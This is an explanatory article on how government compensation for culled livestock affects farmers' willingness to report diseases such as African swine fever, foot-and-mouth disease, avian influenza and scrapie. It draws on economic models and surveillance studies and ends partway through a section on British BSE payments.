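# Compensation for culled livestock and farmers' willingness to report disease

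## Culling, compensation and why early reports matter

Governments often respond to a dangerous animal disease by killing every animal in the infected herd or flock, and sometimes healthy animals nearby as well. They usually pay the owners compensation, also called indemnity. The World Bank's *Enhancing Control of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza in Developing Countries through Compensation* (2006) dates the first documented schemes to 1866, when the Cattle Disease Prevention Act compensated British and Irish owners for cattle slaughtered because of rinderpest, or cattle plague. The United States followed in 1884.

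The farmer is the person most likely to notice the first sick animal, but calling a vet can mean losing the whole herd. A farmer can instead wait and hope, bury the dead quietly, or sell the rest before anyone else notices, which the literature calls an emergency sale. The economist David Hennessy uses the blunter phrase "shoot, shovel and shut up" in *Culling and Indemnities in Management of Infectious Animal Disease* (2016). Compensation is supposed to make reporting the better choice. In Australia that is its main official aim, according to Animal Health Australia's *Compensation and Valuation in an EAD Response* (EAD stands for emergency animal disease).

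### How an outbreak comes to light

Killing animals to eliminate an outbreak is known as stamping out. The *Glossary* (2022) in the international code of the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) lists three parts to the policy: killing the affected and suspect animals, along with exposed animals in other herds where appropriate; disposing of the carcasses; and cleaning and disinfecting the premises. In a routine case in November 2026, Polish veterinary authorities confirmed avian influenza at two sites and moved to cull more than 22,800 birds, disinfect, and set up restricted zones (Xinhua, *Over 22,800 birds to be culled following bird flu outbreaks in Poland*, 2026).

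None of this can start until the authorities know which farm to visit. The law makes certain diseases notifiable, meaning that owners and vets must report suspected cases. But only they know what they suspected, so it is hard to prove that someone kept quiet. Hennessy points out that a farmer may honestly be unsure, and that neighbouring herds may fall ill at almost the same time.

In practice, governments rely heavily on passive surveillance, in which farmers and vets report suspected disease, as opposed to active surveillance, in which inspectors go out to look for it. In *Epidemiological analysis of African swine fever in the European Union during 2025*, Ståhl, Boklund and colleagues (2026) report that 84 percent of the 585 outbreaks on EU pig holdings that year were found because somebody suspected disease in the animals. Routine testing of dead pigs found another 9 percent, and tracing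 contacts from known outbreaks found 7 percent. Active testing of apparently healthy pigs found none, although active programmes accounted for about 150,000 of the samples that laboratories analysed. On holdings with more than 1,000 pigs, routine tests on dead animals found 24 of 37 outbreaks, but most outbreaks were on holdings with fewer than 100. These figures cover only detected outbreaks, so they exclude any herd that fell sick and was sold without being reported.

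The decision to report also looks like the weakest step when vets estimate each step of detection separately. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* includes estimates for foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on North African smallholdings. Vets from Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia put the chance that an infected animal shows signs at 95 percent, the chance that the farmer or herder notices them at 95 percent, and the chance that anyone then contacts a vet at 70 percent. Together, these estimates imply that about 63 percent of cases are reported to a vet, with most of the loss at the last step. The figures are impressions from a 2019 workshop, so they are weak evidence.

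Conrady, Mortensen and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Spread and Effects of Mitigation Strategies*, simulated thousands of epidemics in Denmark, each starting in a different herd and spreading unnoticed for 21 days before an owner reported it. They tested 14 additions to the basic controls, including vaccination and wider restriction zones, and found no significant benefit, but the date of detection had a large effect. When they delayed detection by a week, to day 28, in epidemics that began in herds with heavy animal traffic, the best strategy shifted from basic controls to pre-emptive culling, mainly because response teams were overstretched. So one farmer's late report can lead to the culling of other farmers' herds that nobody has shown to be infected. Britain in 2001 is the best-known real case of a virus reaching many farms before the first report.

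### Three diseases

African swine fever infects domestic pigs and wild boar. The acute form causes high fever and bleeding in the skin, and usually kills within 6 to 13 days, with mortality of up to 100 percent. Milder strains produce vaguer signs over a much longer period. The disease does not infect people, according to WOAH's *African swine fever*. It reached China, the first Asian country affected, in August 2018.

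Foot-and-mouth disease affects cloven-hoofed animals, chiefly cattle, pigs, sheep and goats. It can infect nearly every animal in a herd, but it kills only 1 to 5 percent of adults, and most adults recover in two to three weeks (WOAH technical card *Foot and Mouth Disease*, 2021). Blisters and lameness are easy to see in dairy cattle, but many sheep show few signs or none, and animals can shed virus up to four days before signs appear (WOAH technical card, 2021). The disease is not a public health risk (WOAH leaflet *Foot and Mouth Disease*, 2022).

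Highly pathogenic avian influenza infects poultry, wild birds and now mammals, including cattle in the United States. According to the World Bank, chickens and other farmed birds usually die within 72 hours of showing symptoms. The virus can also infect people, so WOAH's *High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza (HPAI) Situation Report 88* (2026) includes advice to protect anyone in close contact with sick livestock. Even in September 2026, a quiet month with 20 poultry outbreaks, about 467,000 birds died or were culled, according to WOAH's *High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza (HPAI) Situation Report 87* (2026).

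These differences affect a farmer's temptation not to report. Animals with swine fever or avian influenza will probably die soon, so a farmer hoping to sell them has to do it quickly. With foot-and-mouth disease, a farmer who doesn't report may still have most of the adult herd a month later.

### What the farm loses

Suppose a farm has 400 pigs that would each sell for $200 at the farm gate, giving the herd a market value of $80,000. If the virus then infects the herd, a buyer who knew about it would pay almost nothing. "Market value" could therefore mean $80,000 or close to zero, depending on whether the compensation scheme prices the pigs before or after infection. Hennessy notes that the United States uses the value of an uninfected animal.

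After the cull, the sheds stand empty for five months and the farmer loses $25,000 in profit. This is a consequential loss, meaning a loss caused by the outbreak other than that of the animals themselves. Other examples are movement bans that force farmers to keep feeding animals after it stops being profitable, the extra cost of restocking, and customers who switch permanently to another supplier. Compensation schemes almost never cover such losses. Australia's exclude lost profit, production and markets, though an owner with permission to restock may qualify for a top-up if replacement animals cost more than the original payment.

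Outbreaks also cause indirect losses to feed mills, hotels and everyone else who depends on the livestock trade, which no public compensation scheme covers. The World Bank cites an Italian avian influenza epidemic of 1999–2000 in which compensation for birds came to $122 million and these indirect losses to more than $400 million.

### Why governments pay, and how much each reason requires

One reason is that the state is taking private property. Many legal systems require payment for that, and in the United States the standard is fair market value, the price that a willing buyer and seller would agree on if both knew the relevant facts. Under a literal reading, our farmer would get very little for dying pigs, while a neighbour whose healthy herd was culled as a precaution would get the full $80,000.

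The payment needed to encourage an early report depends on how much the farmer could make by not reporting. Suppose a dealer offers $50,000 for the animals, no questions asked, and the farmer could restock immediately. If reporting would leave the farm empty for five months, at a loss of $25,000, compensation would have to reach $75,000 to match the dealer's offer, ignoring the risk of getting caught and any concern for the neighbours. If the dealer offered $10,000, compensation of $35,000 would be enough.

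Cooperation with the cull comes later, when officials already know about the disease and need owners to let them onto their land. Many of the owners they need to persuade may have healthy animals, so compensation has to be closer to full value. *A knowledge, attitude and practices assessment of control measures for bovine tuberculosis* describes what happens without compensation. South African farmers in its discussion groups said they did not trust the government to pay, and veterinary officials described cattle that tested positive but were not removed. This is evidence about cooperation after a diagnosis, but writers on compensation often use such evidence to draw conclusions about reporting.

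Fairness matters too. A farmer who took every precaution and was unlucky has a decent claim to the $25,000 as well, while one who ignored the rules might deserve less than the pigs were worth. The claim is stronger in poor countries, where a few birds may be a large share of what a household owns. The World Bank accepts this argument but wants poverty relief kept separate from compensation, arguing that mixing the two usually makes disease control worse.

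A compensation scheme can serve several of these purposes at once, but no single payment rate can be right for all of them. Hennessy identifies a further conflict, because a payment high enough to get every case reported also weakens farmers' incentive to pay for biosecurity, the precautions that keep disease off a farm or stop it leaving. Economists call this moral hazard. The other half of the problem, which they call adverse selection, is that owners know more than the government about whether their herds are infected. Hennessy proposes adding a penalty for owners who fail to report, either a lower payment or a fine.

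Indemnity also differs from insurance, disaster relief and bounties. Insurance is a contract that the farmer buys in advance. In parts of Europe it covers the consequential losses that the state leaves out, but few farmers buy it; the World Bank put participation in the Netherlands below 10 percent. Disaster relief helps a business or household recover, whether or not the owner reported anything. A bounty pays for the information itself, however little the animals are worth. In practice, these categories overlap. At the time of the World Bank team's study, Denmark paid 20 percent above the value of culled animals to cover consequential losses. The same team suggested considering a bonus for farmers who report the first case in a region, which would in effect be a bounty.

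### The claim, and what would support it

The usual claim is that farmers hide disease and sell sick animals when compensation is too low, comes too late, or leaves some of them out. The World Bank's team, which strongly recommended compensation, conceded in 2006 that there was "little existing work" showing that higher payments go with more reporting. Its evidence was a body of case studies linking underpayment to the spread of disease.

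The most direct test is to change the payment and count the reports, and the United States did something close to this with scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep. The government reset the indemnity several times between 1952 and 1995. The economists Kuchler and Hamm, whose work Hennessy summarises, found that farmers turned in more animals when the payment was high relative to the market price, and that the response was more than proportional. Farmers also rushed to hand animals in when they learned in 1993 that the programme would end. This is good evidence that owners respond to the payment, but weaker evidence about emergencies, because scrapie was a long-standing disease rather than a sudden invasion, and a count of animals doesn't show whether anyone reported earlier. The count could also have risen because there was more disease.

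Surveys can explore farmers' motives, but respondents' herds are not at stake when they answer. Vredenberg, van Schaik and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and professional relationships drive participation in passive cattle health surveillance*, asked Dutch farmers and vets to imagine a herd of 100 cows. On average, the farmers said they would call their vet at 2.3 adult deaths a week, and the vets said they would call the authorities at 5.6. Only 85 farmers and 63 vets finished the questionnaires, and many were recruited at a trade fair or professional meetings, so they may be more willing than most to report. Stated-preference studies ask what people would do or accept under described conditions. In one common form, the discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between schemes that differ in, for example, payment rate and delay. This can isolate the effect of one feature of a payment,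 which real outbreaks rarely allow, but the choices are still hypothetical.

It is also worth checking whether a survey measured what its authors discuss. *Understanding the knowledge, attitudes, and practices of stakeholders*, about African swine fever in one Philippine municipality, suggests that doubts about the size and timing of compensation "may have influenced" reporting. This is a reasonable guess by the researchers and should be treated as a guess rather than a survey finding.

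Investigations by official inquiries, auditors, journalists and visiting experts provide the best evidence that farmers hide outbreaks and sell animals before they can be culled. They can establish, for example, that a particular farmer sold a particular herd three days before the vet came. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because investigators go where things went wrong and miss the farmers who hid an outbreak successfully. Farmers explaining themselves afterwards also have a motive to blame the compensation. Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because a government that pays promptly probably has better vets and laboratories too.

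Models fill some of the gaps. The Danish simulation helps estimate the cost of delay, but its financial estimates are uncertain. Its direct losses were 27.9 percent higher than those in an earlier Danish model that predicted a similar number of infected farms. It can't show how compensation affects reporting, because the researchers chose the day of the first report as an input. Formal economic models instead start from the farmer's decision whether to report, and calculate what a farmer who has seen the first sick animal would gain by reporting it.

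## What a farmer gains and loses by reporting

In the earlier example, a dealer offered $50,000 for a sick herd, and the government had to pay $75,000 to match the offer because reporting also cost the farmer $25,000 in lost profit. That calculation assumed that the government's money was certain and immediate, and that nobody would catch the farmer selling. Without those assumptions, and still in a simplified form, a farmer who cares only about money reports if

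p·d·T − C ≥ (1 − q)·S − q·F

The left-hand side is the value of reporting. T is the payment, p is the chance that the farmer gets it, and d is a discount for delay, since money in six months is worth less than money today. C is the loss from reporting that compensation doesn't cover. The right-hand side is the value of an emergency sale. S is the sale price, q is the chance that the authorities find out, and F is the penalty. The formula assumes that a farmer who gets caught also loses the sale money. If p and d are 1 and q is 0, it reduces to T ≥ S + C, which is the earlier calculation.

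Economists call a scheme incentive-compatible if people do best for themselves by doing what the scheme wants, which here means reporting at once.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a herd is worth $100,000 when healthy and the government promises $70,000 in compensation for it. The farmer has seen neighbours wait for earlier payments that never came, and puts the chance of being paid at 50 percent. Any payment would take six months to arrive. The farmer would have to borrow at 3 percent a month until then, so each dollar paid would be worth about 84 cents today. Reporting also brings $10,000 of losses that the compensation doesn't cover. A dealer offers $50,000 for the herd, and a farmer who accepts has a 20 percent chance of being caught and fined $10,000.

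Reporting is then worth about $19,300 and selling $38,000, so the farmer sells. The table shows what happens if the government improves only the payment.

| Change to the payment | Value of reporting | Does the farmer report? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $19,300 | No |
| It arrives at once | $25,000 | No |
| It rises to full market value | $31,900 | No |
| It arrives at once, at full market value | $40,000 | Yes, just |
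| It becomes certain | $48,600 | Yes |

Certainty has the largest effect here because p, d and T are multiplied together, and p starts furthest below its maximum. Making the payment certain doubles its expected value, while paying full market value adds 43 percent and paying at once adds 19 percent. In a country where farmers already trust the government to pay, raising p, the probability of payment, would add little, and the compensation rate or the uncovered losses would matter more.

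Even a very cautious farmer would sell to the dealer rather than report. A farmer who reports has an even chance of ending up with $48,600 or losing $10,000. A farmer who sells has a four-in-five chance of ending up with $50,000 and a one-in-five chance of losing $10,000. Selling therefore offers a larger gain, a better chance of getting it, and the same possible loss.

The government could also try to make selling less attractive. With the original payment, the fine would have to exceed $103,000, more than the herd is worth, or the chance of getting caught would have to rise from 20 to about 51 percent. If the government instead raised only the compensation rate, it would have to promise about $115,000 for a $100,000 herd. If it only made payment more reliable, the farmer would have to believe that the chance of being paid was at least 82 percent.

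The formula treats reporting as a single choice, but a farmer with a sick animal can decide each day whether to report or wait. Valeeva and Backus (2007) modelled reporting as a series of choices for Dutch pig farmers facing classical swine fever, a contagious disease without obvious signs. They argue that the incubation period and the visibility of the signs matter greatly when designing payments for early disclosure. A farmer who can't tell swine fever from an ordinary illness may wait without meaning to hide anything. Once the signs are obvious, the animals are harder to sell.

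### The uncovered losses

A farmer's losses from reporting disease are easy to underestimate. According to Hennessy, governments often pay for the animals and their disposal, and mostly pay for testing, but typically leave the farmer to pay for cleaning. They don't compensate for a damaged reputation or the loss of skilled workers whom the farm has to let go. Ranjan and Lubowski (2004), in *A Model of Producer Incentives for Livestock Disease Management*, add that prices fall when the disease becomes public, so an owner who reports may get less for any animals that survive.

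The loss from standing empty depends heavily on the type of farm. In *The Economics of Managing Infectious Wildlife Disease When Livestock are at Risk*, Horan and Wolf estimated that a year without animals costs American farms about $1,160 per dairy cow and $127 per feeder steer (a young male raised for beef). These figures are lost revenue minus the feed, vet bills and other expenses that an empty farm avoids. At those rates, a 100-cow dairy standing empty for six months would lose about $58,000, and a farm with 100 steers about $6,400.

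Michigan farmers whose herds had bovine tuberculosis seem to have noticed the difference. They could choose between culling the whole herd and testing it repeatedly, slaughtering only the animals that tested positive. The full cull was chosen for all 29 infected beef herds, and testing for both infected dairy herds. These choices fit the estimates, though two dairy herds is a small sample.

C should include only losses that the farmer could avoid by keeping quiet. If a secret sale would leave the sheds empty for as long as reporting would, the lost profit appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. Horan and Wolf compare losses this way in their reporting condition, which implies that compensation at market value alone may be too little when reporting shuts a farm down for longer than hiding the disease would.

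Some of the loss from reporting can come years later. *Shepherd's Dilemma* (Sheriff and Osgood, 2005) studies herders in the Horn of Africa who export lambs to the Middle East. Outbreaks of Rift Valley fever, which can kill people, had led importers to boycott the region's livestock. Herders could recognise the disease from an unusual number of abortions in the flock, but they were reluctant to report these signs to a proposed forecasting system, partly because they feared buyers would blacklist them.

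In Sheriff and Osgood's two-period model, a buyer who learns that a herder's sheep are sick refuses to buy from that herder in the second period. To get an honest answer in the first period, the buyer has to offer a premium for sick sheep that makes up for the income the herder will lose. A promise to forget the information would widen the options, but herders have little reason to believe it. The journal version, *Disease Forecasts and Livestock Health Disclosure* (2010), concludes that cash alone does not ensure disclosure when buyer and herder deal repeatedly and the animals' health persists. Hennessy infers from this work that the payment might have to be so high that owners would report healthy herds as sick.

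These models are about private buyers. A government that pays compensation doesn't have to buy the farmer's next herd, but the farmer's customers can read the official list of infected premises.

### Precautions before infection, honesty after it

Raising compensation makes farmers more willing to report disease, but it also makes an infection less costly to them. Gramig, Horan and Wolf modeled this conflict in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection* (2008; journal version 2009).

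In one model, a farmer starts with a healthy herd and decides how much to spend on biosecurity. Spending more lowers both the chance of infection and the share of the herd likely to fall ill (the prevalence). The government can't see how much care the farmer takes or, later, whether the herd is infected. A farmer who reports gets a payment after officials test and cull. If the farmer doesn't report, government surveillance may find the disease anyway. If it doesn't, the farmer culls privately and sells the animals for whatever they will bring.

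Covering every loss would be a mistake because it could leave a careful farmer better off with the disease than without it. Suppose a farm makes $40,000 a year before paying for biosecurity, and spends $5,000 on it. In a healthy year the farmer keeps $35,000. In the model, precautions are useless once the herd is infected, so the farmer stops paying for them. If compensation then covers both the animals and the lost business, the farmer keeps the full $40,000. Gramig and colleagues conclude that farmers have to bear some of the loss if they are to spend anything on prevention.

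Gramig and colleagues use the payment to encourage biosecurity and add a fine to encourage reporting, so that one payment doesn't have to do both. The government doesn't know which farmers have the most to gain by hiding disease, so it sets a single fine high enough to make reporting worthwhile for all of them. It can then design the payment around prevention.

In this scheme, a farmer caught hiding disease still receives the payment, minus a fine. If the fine is f, the last term of the inequality changes from −q·F to q·(T − f). The fine must therefore be much larger to have the same effect. If the government is certain to pay $70,000 immediately, a fine of $10,000 leaves the caught farmer with $60,000, which is more than the dealer offered. To leave that farmer $10,000 out of pocket, as in the worked example, the fine would have to be $80,000. Gramig and colleagues allow the fine to exceed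 the payment. They separate the two amounts partly because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but doesn't require it to reward reporting.

### Paying less when more of the herd is sick

The government can't observe biosecurity, but after a report it can test the herd and measure the prevalence. In the model, careful farms are more likely to have small outbreaks, so a low prevalence is evidence of care. The payment takes this form:

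payment = value of animals lost + consequential losses − normal profit + k

Here k is the farmer's income after the outbreak. If the government could observe biosecurity directly, it would pay only farmers who had taken the required precautions, and k would be the same whether the disease had reached five animals or fifty. Because it can't, k has to depend on prevalence. Farmers with very few infected animals end up with more income than they would if the government could observe biosecurity, and farmers with many end up with less. Over at least part of the range of prevalence, the compensation payment falls as more animals are infected, even though the farmer's losses grow.

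In the United States, by contrast, Gramig and colleagues report that the government pays the disease-free value of the animals, so the total rises with the number infected. They warn that without a penalty for failing to report, this may even give farmers a reason to want an infection. They consider Belgium and the Netherlands closer to their proposal. After outbreaks of classical swine fever and foot-and-mouth disease, both countries stopped paying for animals that had already died and paid only part of the value of sick ones. A farmer there loses money by waiting to report, and the government doesn't have to prove that anyone hid anything.

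The proposal's weakness is that prevalence is useful as evidence only if biosecurity affects it. With a very contagious virus, most of a careful farmer's herd may be infected soon after the first case. Gramig and colleagues say this could happen with diseases including foot-and-mouth disease, classical swine fever, and two infections of poultry, highly pathogenic avian influenza and exotic Newcastle disease. For these diseases, they would not reduce compensation for high prevalence, but would still reward farmers whose herds turned out to have little infection. This makes the proposal much weaker in the emergencies where governments most need early reports.

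When the payment falls, reporting also depends more on the fine. Suppose the farmer in the worked example discovers the disease late, when half the herd is sick, and the payment drops from $70,000 to $40,000. Even if the payment is certain, reporting is worth only $23,500, while the sale is worth $38,000. In the model this doesn't matter, because the fine is always large enough to deter the sale. Horan and Wolf, two of the model's three authors, list the feasibility of such fines as a limitation in their presentation. Hennessy is more doubtful, and notes that in some countries it may be hard to jail someone for failing to report a mere suspicion. He adds that once an outbreak has begun, a government may find it politically impossible to refuse to pay farmers who broke the rules. Farmers may half expect this and ignore the threat of losing the payment.

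### A lower and an upper limit

Jin and McCarl (2006) argue in *Animal Disease Related Pre-event Investment and Post-event Compensation* that compensation has to be high enough that farmers don't hide sick animals, but low enough that they don't report too many, bring in animals from outside the outbreak zone, or deliberately produce sick ones. Ranjan and Lubowski similarly argue that cattle owners may submit their cheapest animals for testing or allow the disease to spread when the payment is too high, and may slaughter too many animals for fear of later losses when it is too low.

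In the worked example, a farmer whose payment is certain but takes six months needs about $57,000 to prefer reporting to the sale. A farmer with a healthy herd worth $100,000 would gain by infecting it only if the payment exceeded about $131,000, even ignoring the law. The gap between these rough limits is wide, but it would be much narrower for a farmer whose animals were worth less than the average on which the government based its payment.

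Jin and McCarl don't calculate either limit. In their formal model, farmers receive compensation whether or not they disclose the disease, so the payment cancels out of the reporting decision and the penalty has to do everything. They assume that disclosure costs the farmer more than hiding does, and the penalty that makes the two equal is

penalty = (loss from disclosing − loss from hiding) ÷ chance of detection

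If disclosing an infection costs a farmer $30,000 more than hiding it, and inspectors find one hidden infection in five, the penalty has to be $150,000 to offset the difference. The model therefore supports penalties, but the argument for the two limits is based on ordinary reasoning about what farmers would do.

Another proposal is to pay more to farmers who can show that they invested in prevention. This avoids treating a badly infected herd as proof of carelessness. Officials can check whether a farm bought animal tags or paid for inspections, but they can't easily check whether workers change their boots, and farmers would have a reason to exaggerate.

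### Can one payment do both jobs?

By 2015 economists generally thought that a single payment couldn't encourage both prevention and reporting. Hennessy and Wolf had taken this position in an article later published as *Asymmetric Information, Externalities and Incentives in Animal Disease Prevention and Control* (2018). Fraser replied in *Compensation Payments and Animal Disease* (2016) with a simpler model in which one payment can encourage both, as long as it is well below market value.

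In Fraser's model, a farmer with a herd worth 100 chooses whether to pay for biosecurity and whether to report an outbreak. Biosecurity costs 10 and reduces the chance of an outbreak from 45 to 25 percent. A quick sale of infected animals brings in 50. The farmer has a 10 percent chance of getting caught and, if caught, keeps the sale money but pays a fine equal to the compensation.

Suppose a farmer is indifferent to risk and compensation is D. Selling brings in 50 minus a one-in-ten chance of losing D, so reporting is better if D is above about 45.5. Biosecurity prevents an outbreak one time in five, and each prevented outbreak saves the farmer 100 − D, so it is worth its cost of 10 only if D is below 50. Fraser's farmer dislikes risk, which slightly widens the range in which the farmer does both, to between 45.2 and 50.5 percent of market value. The farmer hides outbreaks if compensation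 is below that range and stops taking precautions if it is above.

The lower end is less than the 50 the farmer would get from a quick sale, because of the chance of a fine. Hennessy and Wolf suggested that the payment must at least match what the farmer could get by quietly selling the animals, but Fraser's example shows that this isn't always necessary.

But the range depends heavily on the cost of biosecurity, the quick-sale price and the risk of an outbreak. If biosecurity costs 8 instead of 10, the range widens to between 45.2 and 60.3 percent. If it costs 12, no payment achieves both aims. A quick-sale price of 55 shrinks the range to less than one percentage point. The range also disappears for the same farmer in a region where outbreaks are more likely than not, because precautions there raise the farmer's average income but make it less predictable. Fraser suggests subsidising biosecurity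 in such regions. There may be no single national rate that suits farms with different costs, dealers and risks.

Fraser acknowledges choosing the numbers to produce a case in which the payment works. Even at a payment of 46, the farmer's expected income is 76.50 from taking precautions and reporting any outbreak, compared with 76.35 from taking precautions and hiding it. Few farmers could estimate their expected income precisely enough to detect that difference.

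In all of Fraser's tests, the successful payments are between 40 and 60 percent of market value. He concludes that Britain's legal requirement to pay full market value is "almost certainly destructive" of the incentive to invest voluntarily in biosecurity. His conclusion depends on two assumptions that favour a low rate: the farmer has no uncovered losses, and the payment is certain and immediate. If reporting an outbreak brings uncovered losses equal to 10 percent of market value, the range for a farmer indifferent to risk rises from 45.5–50 percent to about 54.5–60 percent. With losses of 50 percent, which is plausible for a dairy farm, it rises to 91–100 percent. If there are no uncovered losses but the farmer expects to be paid only half the time, the promised rate must be between about 83 and 100 percent. Full market value is not too generous in these last two cases.

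Fraser shows that a single payment can sometimes serve both purposes, but his figure of 40 to 60 percent is a poor guide to what a real government should offer. Hennessy himself thinks the fear that farmers will respond perversely to overpayment is overblown, because they still bear the costs that compensation leaves out.

### What an emergency sale costs other farmers

These calculations leave out what happens to the animals after the sale. In *Small-scale pig farmers' behavior, silent release of African swine fever virus* (2015), Costard, Zagmutt and colleagues simulated this for herds of 5, 10 and 30 pigs. In each run, the virus spreads through a herd, and the farmer sells the herd between 5 and 35 days after the first pig shows signs. Pigs that look sick go to a slaughterhouse, while those that look healthy go to traders or markets and may then enter other herds.

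The simulation tracks each pig day by day. Signs appear a median of five days after infection but can take up to 19, and a pig becomes infectious a day or two before it looks ill. The researchers varied how easily the virus spread and how accurately the farmer or trader recognised a sick pig, and ran each combination 1,500 times.

In herds of 10 or more, the probability of selling at least one infected pig to a trader or market was high in almost every scenario. The exception was when the virus spread extremely fast and the farmer waited at least 20 days to sell, because few infected pigs still looked healthy by then. In herds of five, the probability fell for the same reason when the farmer waited 15 days or more. In a 30-pig herd with a moderate rate of spread, the worst result came from selling after 25 days, when on average six infected pigs, a fifth of the herd, went to traders or markets.

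Better diagnosis made little difference, because a farmer who can recognise every sick pig still can't recognise one that is infected but has no signs yet. Selling sooner reduced the number of infected pigs leaving the larger herds, but the chance of sending out at least one remained high. A government awareness campaign that teaches farmers to spot the disease gives them better information for deciding whether to sell or report, but if the dealer's offer is still the better one, they may just sell earlier.

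Costard and colleagues conclude that awareness campaigns are unlikely to contribute much unless farmers also get adequate compensation and help with restocking. Their simulation supports the point about awareness. It cannot test the effect of compensation, because every farmer in it sells and none can report, so for that they rely on the experience of Russia, where they attribute widespread underreporting to low payments. Their results also apply only to farmers who sell after seeing a sick pig. Farmers who sell because of a rumour about a neighbour's herd would probably send out fewer infected animals.

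Farmers in several African countries have described such sales. *African Swine Fever Perception, Risk Factors, and Socioeconomic Disparities*, a study of smallholders in Serengeti, Tanzania, reports "panic selling" at reduced prices and secret movements of pigs out of quarantined areas. The simulation leaves out sales of meat from sick and dead pigs. In the Ugandan discussion groups described in *Prevention and Control of African Swine Fever*, participants said they sold such pork to neighbouring communities to recover some of their losses. One said that an owner who wants to keep the disease secret slaughters the pig, sells it quickly and tells people it was "strangled by the tethering rope".

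## How the payment compares with market value

In the worked example, raising compensation from 70 to 100 percent of market value did not persuade the farmer to report, because the payment was still slow and uncertain. Where farmers trust the government to pay, the rate should matter more. The best evidence for this comes from the American campaign against scrapie, in which the government changed the payment several times over four decades and recorded every confirmed case.

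### Four decades of scrapie payments

When the campaign began in 1952, the government paid $75 for an infected registered (pedigree) sheep and $25 for an ordinary one. In fiscal year 1976 it raised these amounts to $90 and $40. From 1979 it paid two-thirds of the animal's appraised value, up to $300 for a registered sheep. *Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs* (Kuchler and Hamm, 2000) used these changes to estimate how strongly farmers responded.

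Kuchler and Hamm divided the maximum payment by the market price of slaughter lambs, because a farmer with an infected ewe could also keep her for breeding or send her to slaughter. By this measure, a fixed $75 payment became less attractive whenever lamb prices rose. The ratio and the number of confirmed cases both drifted down between 1962 and 1977. After the maximum payment more than tripled, cases rose for over a decade.

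To measure the relationship, they assumed that farmers expect this year's ratio to be the same as last year's, and that farmers take time to adjust. Their model has this form:

ln(cases this year) = constant + λ·E·ln(last year's payment ratio) + (1 − λ)·ln(cases last year)

E is the long-run elasticity, the percentage change in cases that goes with a 1 percent change in the payment. λ is the share of the adjustment that happens in one year.

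Kuchler and Hamm estimated λ at about 0.52, the short-run elasticity at 1.75 and the long-run elasticity at 3.39. Suppose farmers turn in 50 confirmed cases a year, and the payment rises by 10 percent relative to lamb prices. The model predicts about 59 cases the following year and, if the higher ratio lasts, about 69 eventually. Kuchler and Hamm say that full adjustment takes just under two years, but their estimate of λ implies that only about three-quarters of it would be complete by then.

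These figures apply to years when the government removed only the infected sheep's maternal bloodline. In 1957–1964 and 1976–1982, a farmer with one confirmed case lost the whole flock, and if the farmer had bought the infected sheep, the seller lost a flock too. The elasticities for those years were somewhat lower, at 1.55 in the short run and 2.99 in the long run, as one would expect if whole-flock culls discouraged reporting. However, the difference is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. The classification of years is also doubtful, because Kuchler and Hamm describe whole-flock culls from the start of the programme but class 1952–1956 among the less restrictive years in their model.

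### More honesty, more searching or more disease?

A case is confirmed only if a sheep is infected and a farmer notices something wrong and decides to report it. Scrapie incubates for months or years, and its early signs are changes in behaviour, followed by rubbing against fixed objects. Kuchler and Hamm assumed that infection was often not obvious, so that a higher payment gave farmers a reason to look harder. Some of the extra cases may therefore have come from farmers searching more carefully rather than reporting more honestly. A farmer whose chickens are dying of avian influenza hardly needs to search, so it would be a mistake to use the scrapie elasticity to predict reporting in such outbreaks.

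A higher payment could also increase the amount of disease. Kuchler and Hamm considered whether farmers might deliberately breed susceptible sheep, and thought it unlikely because even scientists didn't know how scrapie spread. Muhammad and Jones (2008), in *The impact of federal indemnification on livestock biosecurity*, describe a less deliberate route. They divide the effect of a higher payment on reports into two parts:

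change in reports = extra reports of existing disease + reports of new disease caused by weaker biosecurity

Higher payments can increase reports by making farmers more forthcoming or less careful. Neither effect reduces reports, so we can't tell from a rise in reports alone which one caused it. Muhammad and Jones expect farmers to keep using effective precautions even when payments rise.

*Classical sheep scrapie in Great Britain* identified Wales as a high-risk area, but earlier studies had found a low risk there. The paper suggests that differences in reporting may largely explain the contradiction. Almost half the English and Scottish cases came in the first half of the study period, compared with 20 percent of the Welsh cases.

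The American price measure also has problems. Kuchler and Hamm used lamb prices because no consistent series existed for ewes, whose value varied by breed. For the years after 1979 they used the $300 maximum, which a farmer could get only for a sheep appraised at $450 or more. A registered sheep appraised at $150 would have brought $100, only $10 more than under the old rate, but the model treated the payment as having more than tripled. *Epidemiology of reported scrapie in the United States* counts 957 confirmed cases in 581 flocks between 1947 and September 1991, or about 21 a year, so a few farmers could noticeably change the annual total.

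The rise in cases at the end of the programme is harder to attribute to other causes. In fiscal year 1993 the government told farmers it was offering a last payment, and confirmed cases were more than double those of the year before or the years after. Scrapie incubates for so long that its incidence is unlikely to double and then halve that quickly, so farmers were probably turning in sheep that they would otherwise have kept, sold or failed to notice. However, this was a response to a deadline rather than to a higher payment rate. That year the government also introduced a voluntary scheme for certifying flocks as scrapie-free, which may have led some farmers to check their animals.

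Kuchler and Hamm suggest comparing reports with payments to judge whether a disease is disappearing. If reports fall while the payment keeps pace with market prices, infected animals are probably becoming harder to find, but if the payment has fallen behind, farmers may have stopped looking. The modern American programme can also use results from scrapie tests that APHIS, the federal animal health service, carries out at slaughter.

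### Britain doubles its payment for BSE

Until February 1990, the British government paid farmers half the healthy value of a cow confirmed to have bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. If officials slaughtered a suspect cow and found that it was not infected, they paid full value. The more certain a farmer was that a cow had BSE, the less he could therefore expect to receive for reporting it. A farmer who thought the chance was 80 percent could expect 60 percent of the cow's healthy value on average, while one who was certain could expect only 50 percent.

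In January 1990, the agriculture minister David Maclean defended this arrangement, telling Parliament that half was fair for an animal that was "terminally ill and therefore worthless" (Hansard, 1990). That reasonably describes what a known case would fetch, but a farmer who sold the cow before anyone diagnosed it might get much more.

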